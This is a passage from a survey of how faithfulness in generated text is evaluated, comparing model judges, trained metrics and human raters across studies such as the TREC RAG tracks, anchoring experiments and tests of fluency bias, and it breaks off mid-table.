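A model may correct data that conflict with what it learned in training. When a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured how often such conflicts make texts less faithful. They took facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages, made false versions by swapping names, places and dates, and made other versions about invented things. Nine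 models described the data in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany.

The researchers had over 100,000 texts to rate, so they needed a model judge. They rated 540 texts themselves on a scale from 1 to 5 and used these ratings to improve the judge's prompt, testing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then rated another 108 texts that they had not used to improve the prompt. The table shows each judge's agreement with the researchers as weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

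| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high reasoning effort) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the held-out texts, probably because the prompt had been adjusted until DeepSeek gave the right answers on the 540 tuning texts. The held-out texts weren't harder, since the other three judges gave exactly the human score more often on them. Kochelka and colleagues chose Kimi K3 for the full experiment because Claude Opus 5 was too expensive.

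The choice of judge changed the main result. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored texts about false data only 0.05 points lower than texts about true data, while DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the study would have reported a clear tendency for models to be less faithful to false data.

Even the small difference in Kimi K3's scores may come from bias in the judge. Sedoc and colleagues found that model judges usually rank systems as people do but give higher scores. Kimi K3 also gave higher scores than Kochelka and colleagues did on the texts they had rated themselves, by 0.35 points when the data were true but only 0.16 when the data were false. That gap of 0.19 points is about four times the effect being measured.

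Some of the disagreement between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek had little to do with whether the data supported the text, because the faithfulness score also penalised omissions, text in the wrong language and data copied out without being turned into sentences. For 3,337 texts, one judge gave a 1 and the other a 5, and 80% of these texts were meant to be in Upper Sorbian. Many of these disagreements were about whether the text was in the right language or was a proper sentence.

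## Cited answers at TREC 2024: GPT-4o against trained assessors

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and writing a text that cites what they found. This method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes faithfulness easier to check because each citation names the passage that should support the sentence. In 2024, RAG got its own competition at TREC, a yearly series of search competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's labels for answers from that competition with those of NIST-trained assessors.

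GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to only 56% of sentences, but they ranked the competing systems in much the same order. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, probably in part because the label influenced them.

### One sentence and one passage

The questions came from Bing's search logs, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships", and the systems answered them from short passages of web pages. An assessor read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose one of three labels:

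- *Full support*: the passage supports everything in the sentence.
- *Partial support*: the passage supports some of the sentence but not the rest.
- *No support*: the passage is completely irrelevant and supports none of the sentence. Sentences without a citation get this label automatically.

GPT-4o received the same sentence and passage, with similar definitions, and returned only a label. The study covers 45 submissions, 36 topics and 10,907 human labels.

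Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. Checking them all would have left money for far fewer topics, so the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first. A "partial" label therefore doesn't show whether the other passages support the rest of the sentence. For example, one sentence says that Swift's relationship with John Mayer suffered from their 11-year age gap and his reputation as a playboy, and that she felt taken advantage of. The first of its three cited passages mentions the age gap and the reputation but not her feelings, so both the assessor and GPT-4o chose "partial". The missing detail could be invented, or it could be in one of the other two passages. There is also no label for a passage that contradicts the sentence, so the counts can't separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors.

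To score a system, Thakur and colleagues give each sentence a weight $w_i$ of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\text{number of cited sentences}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

An answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation has a precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

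### Disagreement about partial support

For 22 of the topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The table shows the percentage of 6,742 sentences that received each combination of assessor and GPT-4o labels. Some cells were calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
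| Partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

The 56% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, giving 1,211 "no support" labels to their 2,338. It chose a higher label than the assessor for 31% of sentences and a lower one for 13%. The definitions don't explain this, because the assessors' definition of "no support" was, if anything, narrower, which should have led them to use the label less often.

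In 83% of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessor, one of the two had chosen "partial" support, compared with about 65% if labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions. When GPT-4o chose "partial", the assessor chose "none" more often (42% of the time) than "partial" (33%).

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the category is to apply. A sentence says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage as printed says this only about Mayer. The assessor chose "full" and GPT-4o chose "partial". Thakur and colleagues list this as a mistake by GPT-4o, but "partial" is easy to defend because the sentence refers to more than one partner.

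Under the strict rule, which counts both "partial" and "none" as unfaithful, agreement rises to 74% (kappa 0.47). Most of GPT-4o's leniency also disappears, since it rejected 54% of the sentences and the assessors rejected 59%. But GPT-4o still accepted about a quarter of the sentences the assessors rejected, which is a lot for anyone who wants to remove unsupported sentences before publication.

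### Agreement on systems

When Thakur and colleagues compared whole systems, Kendall's correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the assessors' was above 0.79 for both precision and recall. A value of 0.79 means the two judges put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. Each system's score averages about 150 labels, so many differences between individual labels cancel out. GPT-4o's leniency still raised the scores, since its labels had an average weight of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the assessors'.

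The organisers repeated the comparison the next year, with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judging support alongside NIST assessors on 17 topics. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. They again report a high rank correlation and call the model a reliable surrogate for people when ranking systems. The model was again more lenient than the assessors, giving the best submission a score of 0.95 where they gave 0.84.

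However, in the published scores, some submissions gained much more from this leniency than others. One gained only 0.04 in recall, while another gained 0.31 and moved from 17th place to 6th. This clearly violates Collot and colleagues' condition for a reliable ranking, that a judge's error rates are the same for every system.

The ranking was also much less reliable for similar systems. The assessors gave 13 submissions a recall between 0.40 and 0.50. The model ordered only 47 of the 78 pairs of these submissions as the assessors did, for a Kendall correlation of 0.21. Some of the mismatch must be noise in the assessors' own scores, because there were only 17 topics. But the result resembles what Deutsch and colleagues found for ROUGE with closely matched systems.

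A high support score also doesn't make an answer useful. The submission with the highest support score in 2025 came last of 20 when assessors checked how many essential facts the answers contained. It covered 6% of them. The submission that covered the most, at 39%, had a support score of only 0.36.

### Seeing the model's label first

For the other 14 topics in 2024, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. The higher agreement in this condition has at least two possible explanations. The label may have prompted assessors to look for evidence they would otherwise have missed. It may also have anchored them, pulling their judgement towards the first answer they saw.

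The study can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody labelled the same sentences both ways and the 14 topics may have been easier.

| | Label hidden (%) | Label shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0 | 72.1 |
| One step apart | 36.6 | 20.4 |
| "Full" against "none" | 7.4 | 7.5 |

All of the improvement in agreement came from fewer disagreements between neighbouring labels. When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, they chose "partial" for 59% of the sentences it had labelled "partial", compared with 33% when they couldn't. But they chose "none" where GPT-4o chose "full" slightly more often when they could see the label (6.3% of sentences, up from 5.9%), which should have become less common if the label had mainly helped them find missed evidence. The assessors apparently overruled labels that looked plainly wrong and accepted those that were debatable, which is what anchoring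 would produce.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows in a controlled experiment how strong anchoring can be. In the experiment, 410 crowd workers labeled the themes in quotations from community discussions, with five workers for each quotation. In the main part, on COVID-19 vaccination in New York, some groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. For the same quotations, the majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them.

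This also made GPT-4 look far more accurate. Its average F1 was 0.47 when scored against answers from workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against answers from workers who had. One theme, "basing decisions on data", appeared 4 times in the first set of answers and 19 times in the second. The suggestions did not save the workers time.

Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a citation, and NIST's assessors had more training than crowd workers, so the effect at TREC was probably smaller. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that agreement dropped only slightly when annotators couldn't see a model's labels for emotions and sentiment, although annotation took about 50% longer. That test had only two annotators and 40 texts.

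A simple precaution is to show people the model's label only after they have chosen their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does. Their first answer is then independent, and they can still correct an oversight. At TREC, only the 56% figure measures independent agreement, and the 72% figure should not count as evidence that GPT-4o is accurate.

### A third opinion on 537 disagreements

Low agreement doesn't show which labels are wrong, so Thakur and colleagues took about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in total, and asked another person to label them from scratch.

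| Condition | Third person agreed with GPT-4o (%) | With the assessor (%) | With neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's label hidden | 51 | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-4o's label shown | 52 | 37 | 11 |

Some of the assessors' errors are hard to dispute. One sentence says that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage says so almost word for word, but the assessor chose "no support". Another assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Harry Styles, although the passage as printed doesn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a sentence.

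The recheck is good evidence that the assessors' labels are not a reliable answer key, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge. GPT-4o's lead of 20 points in the first row applies only to disagreements, which make up 44% of the sentences, so its lead over all the sentences would be about 9 points. The third person's view of the other 56% would not change this lead, because GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label to each of those sentences.

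The third person may also have sided with GPT-4o out of leniency. In this sample, the assessors chose "none" for 47% of the sentences, GPT-4o chose "partial" for about half, and the third person chose "full" for half. GPT-4o had the more generous label in 70% of the disagreements where the labels were hidden, so someone who always picked the more generous label would side with GPT-4o in 70% of them. One more opinion can't show whether the assessors were careless or just stricter than the third person. That would take several independent rechecks.

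A sample made up only of disagreements also can't reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors share. It distorts kappa too, because anyone who agrees with one side must disagree with the other. When the labels were hidden, the third person's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. A kappa of −0.03 would be very poor for a random sample of sentences, but here it partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample.

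### Models that make the same mistakes

Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 sentences to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with the same prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the topics with hidden labels and 0.46 for the others, while its kappa with the assessors was −0.20 and −0.06.

The third person agreed with GPT-4o far less than Llama did, with kappas of only 0.29 and 0.27. If GPT-4o were right in most of these cases, a careful person would have agreed with it too, so the two models seem to share tendencies that people don't. For example, each labelled about half of the sentences "partial". Schroeder and colleagues found the same pattern. In their experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 0.62 with each other but only 0.47 and 0.44 with the crowd workers who saw no suggestions.

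Agreement between two models is thus weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because the second model adds less independent information. This may be why Tamber and colleagues' majority vote did no better than its best member.

### Entailment metrics on citations

Trained metrics have trouble with partial support too. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested seven of them on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. People had labelled the pairs with the same three categories. AutoAIS is an NLI model with 11 billion parameters. BERTScore here compares the statement with the cited text rather than a reference text. The table gives the ROC AUC for distinguishing between each pair of labels.

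| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AlignScore | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| FactCC | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The best metrics separate full support from no support well. The entailment metrics do worst at telling partial support from none, because a passage that supports half a sentence doesn't imply the whole sentence. A good NLI model should therefore score both partial support and no support low, which isn't a fault under the strict rule. BERTScore has more trouble telling partial support from full support, because it measures similarity and a partly supporting passage still resembles the sentence.

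BERTScore and a related metric, BARTScore, were also better than AutoAIS at a different task, finding the supporting text among many candidates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text causes more errors in entailment metrics such as AutoAIS, though no metric was best at every task.

This study didn't include model judges, but *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) compared them with NLI models on explanations of why a political claim is true or false. The researchers removed the citations to one piece of evidence from an explanation and asked five crowd workers which sentences should cite it. If the workers picked the sentences that had originally cited it, the citations were probably accurate. Language models and two NLI models then did the same task.

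The language models agreed with the workers much more than the NLI models did. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the NLI models receiving each sentence on its own. A language model given the whole explanation can identify what "such posts" refers to in a sentence about a long-running scam, but an NLI model given only that sentence can't. TREC's procedure has a similar problem, because GPT-4o received sentences like "This relationship inspired her song" without the rest of the answer.

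Better agreement didn't make the language models' conclusions reliable. Xing and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 writes better-cited explanations from evidence selected by people or by GPT-4 itself. GPT-4's own selection was better according to the workers' answers (an F1 of 0.74 against 0.63). All six language models that judged the explanations found the reverse, including GPT-4, which gave 0.62 for its own selection and 0.69 for the human one. GPT-3.5 also overestimated quality, scoring the explanations from human-selected evidence at 0.83. Agreement among the six judges doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be making the same mistake.

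### Citations filtered by a model

When a model judge decides the scores, competitors can use a similar model to prepare their answers. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes systems that did this at TREC in 2025 by removing citations that a model considered unsupported. In RAGTIME, a competition for reports based on documents in several languages, filtering raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99. All the variants scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, the precision of different variants ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the automatic score no longer distinguished the variants. The paper attributes this to circularity, since the filter and the judge worked in much the same way.

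Deleting unsupported citations can also raise precision, but it leaves the unsupported claims in the answer. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, used GPT-4.1-mini to filter citations this way. In their own tests, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24% of the units that TREC scores for citations had no citation left.

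The 2026 rules still reward citation support, but the official results that participants published in November 2026 cover only human preferences and how many required facts the answers contain. The results also show why neither measure can replace a measure of support. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team entered that assessors preferred to another on 13 of 17 topics, although it covered fewer of the required facts according to GPT-6.1 Sol. In the team's own tests, separate checks found weak citations that comparisons of whole answers had missed. Changing only the model that compared the answers moved one system's win rate from 17.5% to 45%.

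TREC Auto-Judge, a competition for automatic judges, includes citation support among its criteria. It measures both how well a judge ranks systems and how often it agrees with people on single reports, so poor labels show up even when the ranking is good. Entries for 2026 closed on 14 October.

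## Asking raters to ignore fluency

Citations show a rater where to look for support, but a fluent, confident text can still seem better supported than it is. Raters in faithfulness studies are therefore told to judge only whether the source supports the text, as SCOPE's annotators were.

Asking raters to ignore fluency only partly works. Trained raters often mark well-written texts as unsupported, but crowd workers reported fewer errors when a text was written in a confident tone. Language-model judges gave faithful texts lower scores for bad spelling, even when the prompt asked only about faithfulness.

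The best evidence on whether fluency affects faithfulness ratings comes from showing raters the same content in two styles, because any difference in their ratings must then come from the style. A correlation between fluency and faithfulness ratings is much weaker evidence, since a better system may write more fluently and more faithfully.

### Crowd workers and assertive texts

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. For other texts they asked for very simple or very complex language, and for some they gave no style instruction.

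Crowd workers then checked each text for several kinds of error, two of which matter here. An *inconsistency* misrepresents or changes information in the request, which for a summary includes the article. A *factual error* is false in the real world. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Inconsistencies reported by workers (%) | Inconsistencies found by researchers (%) | Factual errors reported by workers (%) | Factual errors found by researchers (%) |
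|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

As the tone became more assertive, the workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. In cautious texts, the workers reported more than half as many inconsistencies as the researchers found, but in assertive texts they reported about a seventh as many.

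The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, so the rise in real errors could be chance. The fall in the workers' reports is less likely to be chance, because they checked several times as many texts. The study counted only the most common answer among the workers, so an error that only one of four noticed was left out of their total. This helps explain why the workers' figures are low overall, but not why they fall as the tone becomes more assertive.

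However, the content workers saw varied along with the tone, because the models wrote a new text each time. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. When asked how to make sloe gin in a cautious tone, one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Workers may have missed some errors in the assertive texts because there was more text to check.

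Complex language did not have the same effect. Workers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones. The researchers also found errors less often in the complex texts (18.6%, against 25.0% of the simple ones).

Workers were told to judge each kind of error separately where possible, but an earlier part of the study suggests that they couldn't always do so. Some of the responses they saw answered a different request. Workers should have marked these as irrelevant, but not as false more often than other responses, because the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the question. However, they also rated them as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a first impression of a response and let it influence every other judgement.

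Agreement statistics would not have revealed this problem, because raters can make the same mistakes. The workers in that earlier part had an agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance. The paper calls this good.

Asking raters for a single overall score doesn't solve the problem. When other workers rated overall quality, inconsistencies lowered the score much less than refusals did. The overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but we can't tell from this correlation whether people liked the texts because they were assertive.

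### Clarity first, then support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, ask about clarity and support one after the other. Their protocol is called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The system identifies the part of the source that should support it.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
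3. Its full meaning is a statement that makes sense on its own.
4. A reader would accept that statement after the words "according to the source".

For example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a system answers "he was 25 years old". In context, this means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The answer passes if the source says that he was born in February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968, even if it never gives his age.

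A rater first reads the text without the source and says whether all of it is clear. If it is, the rater then sees the source and judges, under the strict rule, whether it fully supports the text.

Hiding the source protects the first question more than the second. With the source in front of them, raters might work out who "he" is even when the text doesn't make this clear. For the second question, they have to read the text to check whether the source supports it, so its style can't be hidden. The first question removes garbled texts, which might otherwise lose marks for the wrong reason, but a false text written assertively passes it easily.

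Nine full-time annotators trained for the task rated the texts, with five judging each one. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators. It also gives alpha between the annotators and two of the researchers for 50 texts from each of two collections.

| Texts | Clear (annotators) | Supported (annotators) | Clear (with researchers) | Supported (with researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
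| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Answers in conversations (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Replies in conversations (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |

The annotators and researchers agreed well about support everywhere, even on the news summaries, where they had no real agreement about clarity. One summary says that a Dr Alex Russell "shares his expert advice" and that anyone can improve their tasting skills in four hours. The annotators found this clear, but the researchers didn't. The annotators were generally more lenient on both questions.

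The annotators rated every human-written reply in Wizard of Wikipedia as clear, but only 15.6% as supported by the source. For a model trained to stay close to its source, they rated 99.5% of replies as clear, and 92.4% of those as supported. This shows that people can judge clarity and support separately. It doesn't show that style has no effect on their judgments of support, because the replies also differed in content.

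*SEAHORSE* (2023) includes the AIS question in a longer questionnaire, used for 96,000 summaries in six languages. Raters first see only the summary. If they can't understand it, the questionnaire ends. Otherwise they judge its repetition and grammar. They then see the article and judge whether it supports the summary, and whether the summary captures the main ideas and is concise.

Alpha for support was 0.47, well below Rashkin and colleagues' figures, although both studies used trained, full-time raters. The studies also used different texts and languages, so the longer form may not explain the difference. Alpha for grammar was even lower, at 0.35, despite raw agreement of 89%, probably because most of the summaries were grammatical.

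In this study too, raters sometimes found the less fluent system more faithful. Google's PaLM wrote grammatical summaries 79% of the time when given one example and 90% of the time after fine-tuning, yet raters found slightly more of the one-example summaries supported by the article (71% against 69%). *SEAHORSE* attributes this to copying, since the one-example version often repeated the start of the article.

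### Separate scales on one form

More often, studies put several scales on one form. *SummEval* had its raters read the article and then mark each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, with a definition of each. The definitions make clear that these are different qualities, but raters give all four marks with the same impression of the summary in mind.

SummEval's ratings can't really show whether raters judged consistency separately from fluency. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human marks for consistency and 88% of those for fluency were 5s, so most summaries would get the same mark on both scales even if raters separated the two perfectly.

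Agreement between raters on forms with several criteria varies widely. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) found almost no agreement on SummEval's four criteria and suggests that annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, so it kept only coherence and consistency. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters scored opinion summaries on seven scales. Between the first and second rounds, alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.86 for faithfulness and from 0.55 to 0.84 for fluency. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 0.70 to 0.86 across all its scales. It attributes the high agreement on faithfulness to product details that raters could look up.

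But high agreement doesn't show that the scales are independent, because every rater might take a point off faithfulness for clumsy writing.

The organisers of the E2E challenge, a competition for systems that describe restaurants, separated the questions more completely. They collected ratings of naturalness and overall quality separately and hid the data from the people rating naturalness (*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, 2019). Kochelka and colleagues also used a separate fluency judge that didn't see the input facts. Hiding the input stops factual errors from lowering fluency ratings, but fluency can still affect faithfulness ratings because those raters need to see both the source and the text.

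### Choosing the best and worst

Asking raters to compare summaries avoids the problem that one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 5. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested best-worst scaling, in which crowd workers saw four summaries of an article and picked the most and least consistent. Other workers rated the same summaries on scales. In another version, workers picked the best and worst summaries and also scored the difference between them from 1 to 3.

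The table gives alpha for individual summaries, each rated by three workers. It also gives *split-half reliability*, the correlation between system scores computed from two separate halves of the ratings.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail, alpha | XSum, alpha | CNN/Daily Mail, split-half | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
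| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of difference | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, comparisons gave a much more stable ranking of the systems than the five-point scale did. Most summaries got a 4 or 5, so the scale hardly distinguished them. On XSum, where the systems differed more, the scale gave an equally stable ranking. The split-half figures are rough because there were only four systems.

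The workers weren't very consistent with themselves either. When 43 of them repeated their work a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average.

A forced choice may also make style a factor again. If all four summaries are faithful, a worker still has to pick a best one, and may well pick the best written. The study didn't test for this.

None of these methods came close to the 0.69 that Rashkin and colleagues' annotators reached on summaries from the same collection. Those annotators judged different systems and gave yes-or-no answers, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the gap suggests that training raters matters more than choosing between scales and comparisons.

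### What leaks between a model judge's criteria

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested model judges much more directly. They took 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and table descriptions, and damaged each in 18 ways. Each kind of damage was meant to affect only certain qualities. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, one criterion per prompt.

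The examples below come from a summary in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and will call Brian about it. The figures are average drops in GPT-3.5's scores across all the texts.

| Damage | Example | Drop in fluency | Drop in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | "doesn't kno which brand" | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Wrong verb forms | "Josh want to buying a tablet" | 2.43 | 0.56 |
| Passive voice | "A call will be made to Brian by Josh" | 0.48 | 0.11 |
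| Uncommon phrases | "procure a tablet" | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Invented continuation | Josh hopes for advice within his budget | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Negation | "Josh will not call Brian" | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Conflicting facts | "Apple is the best brand" | 2.80 | 3.49 |

The largest effect of one quality on another's score was that of content on style. Conflicting facts lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points, although the sentences were perfectly fluent. The prompt included the source even for fluency ratings. Hiding it, as the E2E organisers did, would presumably prevent most of this effect.

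The effect of style on faithfulness scores is smaller here but more worrying. Spelling mistakes lowered the faithfulness score more than reversing a statement did. The original texts scored around 5, so a faithful summary with spelling mistakes would get about 4.3 on average, and a well-spelled one with a reversed statement about 4.6. This is direct evidence of bias, because a misspelled word doesn't change whether the source supports the summary.

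Ordinary changes of style, such as the passive voice or uncommon phrases, lowered faithfulness scores by only about 0.1 points, though. Current language models rarely misspell words, so spelling errors should have little effect on the scores when all the texts come from these models. The effect could be larger when a judge compares their texts with human writing or with the output of much weaker systems.

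Hu and colleagues also tried to stop other qualities of the text from affecting the models' scores on a given criterion. Telling the models to rely only on that criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Having them list the relevant problems first, or check their own evaluations afterwards, didn't reliably help either. Even with no criterion in the prompt, the models reacted to grammar and contradictions in much the same way, so this seems to be their default behaviour.

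Wording made more difference to people than to GPT-3.5. Forty annotators compared original and damaged versions of four texts. When they had a detailed definition of each criterion, their most common answer matched the researchers' expectations 94% of the time. This fell to 77% when they had little more than the criterion's name. GPT-3.5's scores hardly depended on how detailed the definition was. Four texts are very few, and seeing both versions side by side makes the changes obvious, but this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the instruction itself on people.

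GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing damage but worse at ignoring what it should have ignored. Reversing a statement lowered the overall quality score GPT-4 gave by 1.93 points, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 might therefore not share GPT-3.5's odd ranking of spelling mistakes and reversed statements.

These models date from 2023, but newer work still reports the problem. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), whose judges include DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, found that models tend to give similar scores on every criterion even when a text is clearly weaker on some. It suggests judging each criterion independently, though this costs more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments for the same reason. Separate prompts are sensible because GPT-4's consistency scores can otherwise follow the coherence scores it has just given. But Hu and colleagues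 used separate prompts and still found that a text's quality on one criterion affected its scores on others.

### Rewording and hedging

Another direct test is to reword text without changing its meaning. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, paraphrases and synonyms hardly affected a GPT-4o-mini judge, consistent with the small effects of style that Hu and colleagues found. Trained metrics are less stable. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve their meaning, such as simplifying them or using a smaller vocabulary, and the metrics' scores still changed. An NLI model found few contradictions between the original and rewritten summaries, except where the rewriting introduced negation. This suggests that most rewrites preserved the meaning, but it isn't conclusive because NLI models can also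 react to wording.

Like the crowd workers, model judges seem to mark down uncertain language. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested them with phrases that express certainty or doubt without changing whether an answer is correct. Most of the judges were biased against such phrases, especially those expressing doubt. This is direct evidence about the effect of style, but on judgements of correctness rather than of faithfulness to a source. According to the paper, human judges go by correctness instead, which is hard to reconcile with Hosking and colleagues' results.

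*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Its judges saw an answer along with the reasoning behind it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning with four true statements, almost all the judges accepted fewer answers. The paper attributes this to lost fluency, but the statements were also irrelevant, and a judge could reasonably trust an answer less for that reason.

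It isn't always clear what counts as style. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) has language models rewrite scientific claims, for example to suit a particular conference, and counts how often this changes a verifier's verdict on whether the evidence supports them. Human annotators check that each rewrite keeps the same factual meaning. Their guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, differing only in tone. But a method that wins three tests out of five arguably outperforms its rival, but not consistently, so a verifier would be right to accept only the weaker claim.

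If an article says that a drug may reduce pain and the summary says that it reduces pain, the summary is more assertive and also unfaithful. A rater told to ignore tone could miss this error, so the instructions should say that a text must not sound more certain than its source.

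## Rechecking the human labels

Tests of metrics and model judges usually treat human labels as the correct answers. If a rater misses an error, a metric that finds it is marked wrong. Several studies have therefore rechecked the labels, mostly using language models to pick out the doubtful ones.

Studies that rechecked the human labels found many wrong ones in standard benchmarks. They are much less convincing about why people get labels wrong or how much better the models would score against correct labels.

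### Minimum or mean

If each supported sentence in a summary scores 1 and each unsupported sentence scores 0, the summary's label under the strict rule is the minimum score. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence is therefore labelled 0, or unfaithful, even though its mean score is 0.67. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) ask whether people who label whole summaries apply this rule or accept a summary when most of it is supported.

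The benchmarks they used have only one label per summary, so they had five small or medium-sized open-weight models label every sentence, and checked whether the minimum or the mean of these labels correlated better with the human label. AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries, and AggreFact-Other contains mostly short answers to questions. DiverSumm has longer summaries of reports, papers and meetings, and HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

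| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
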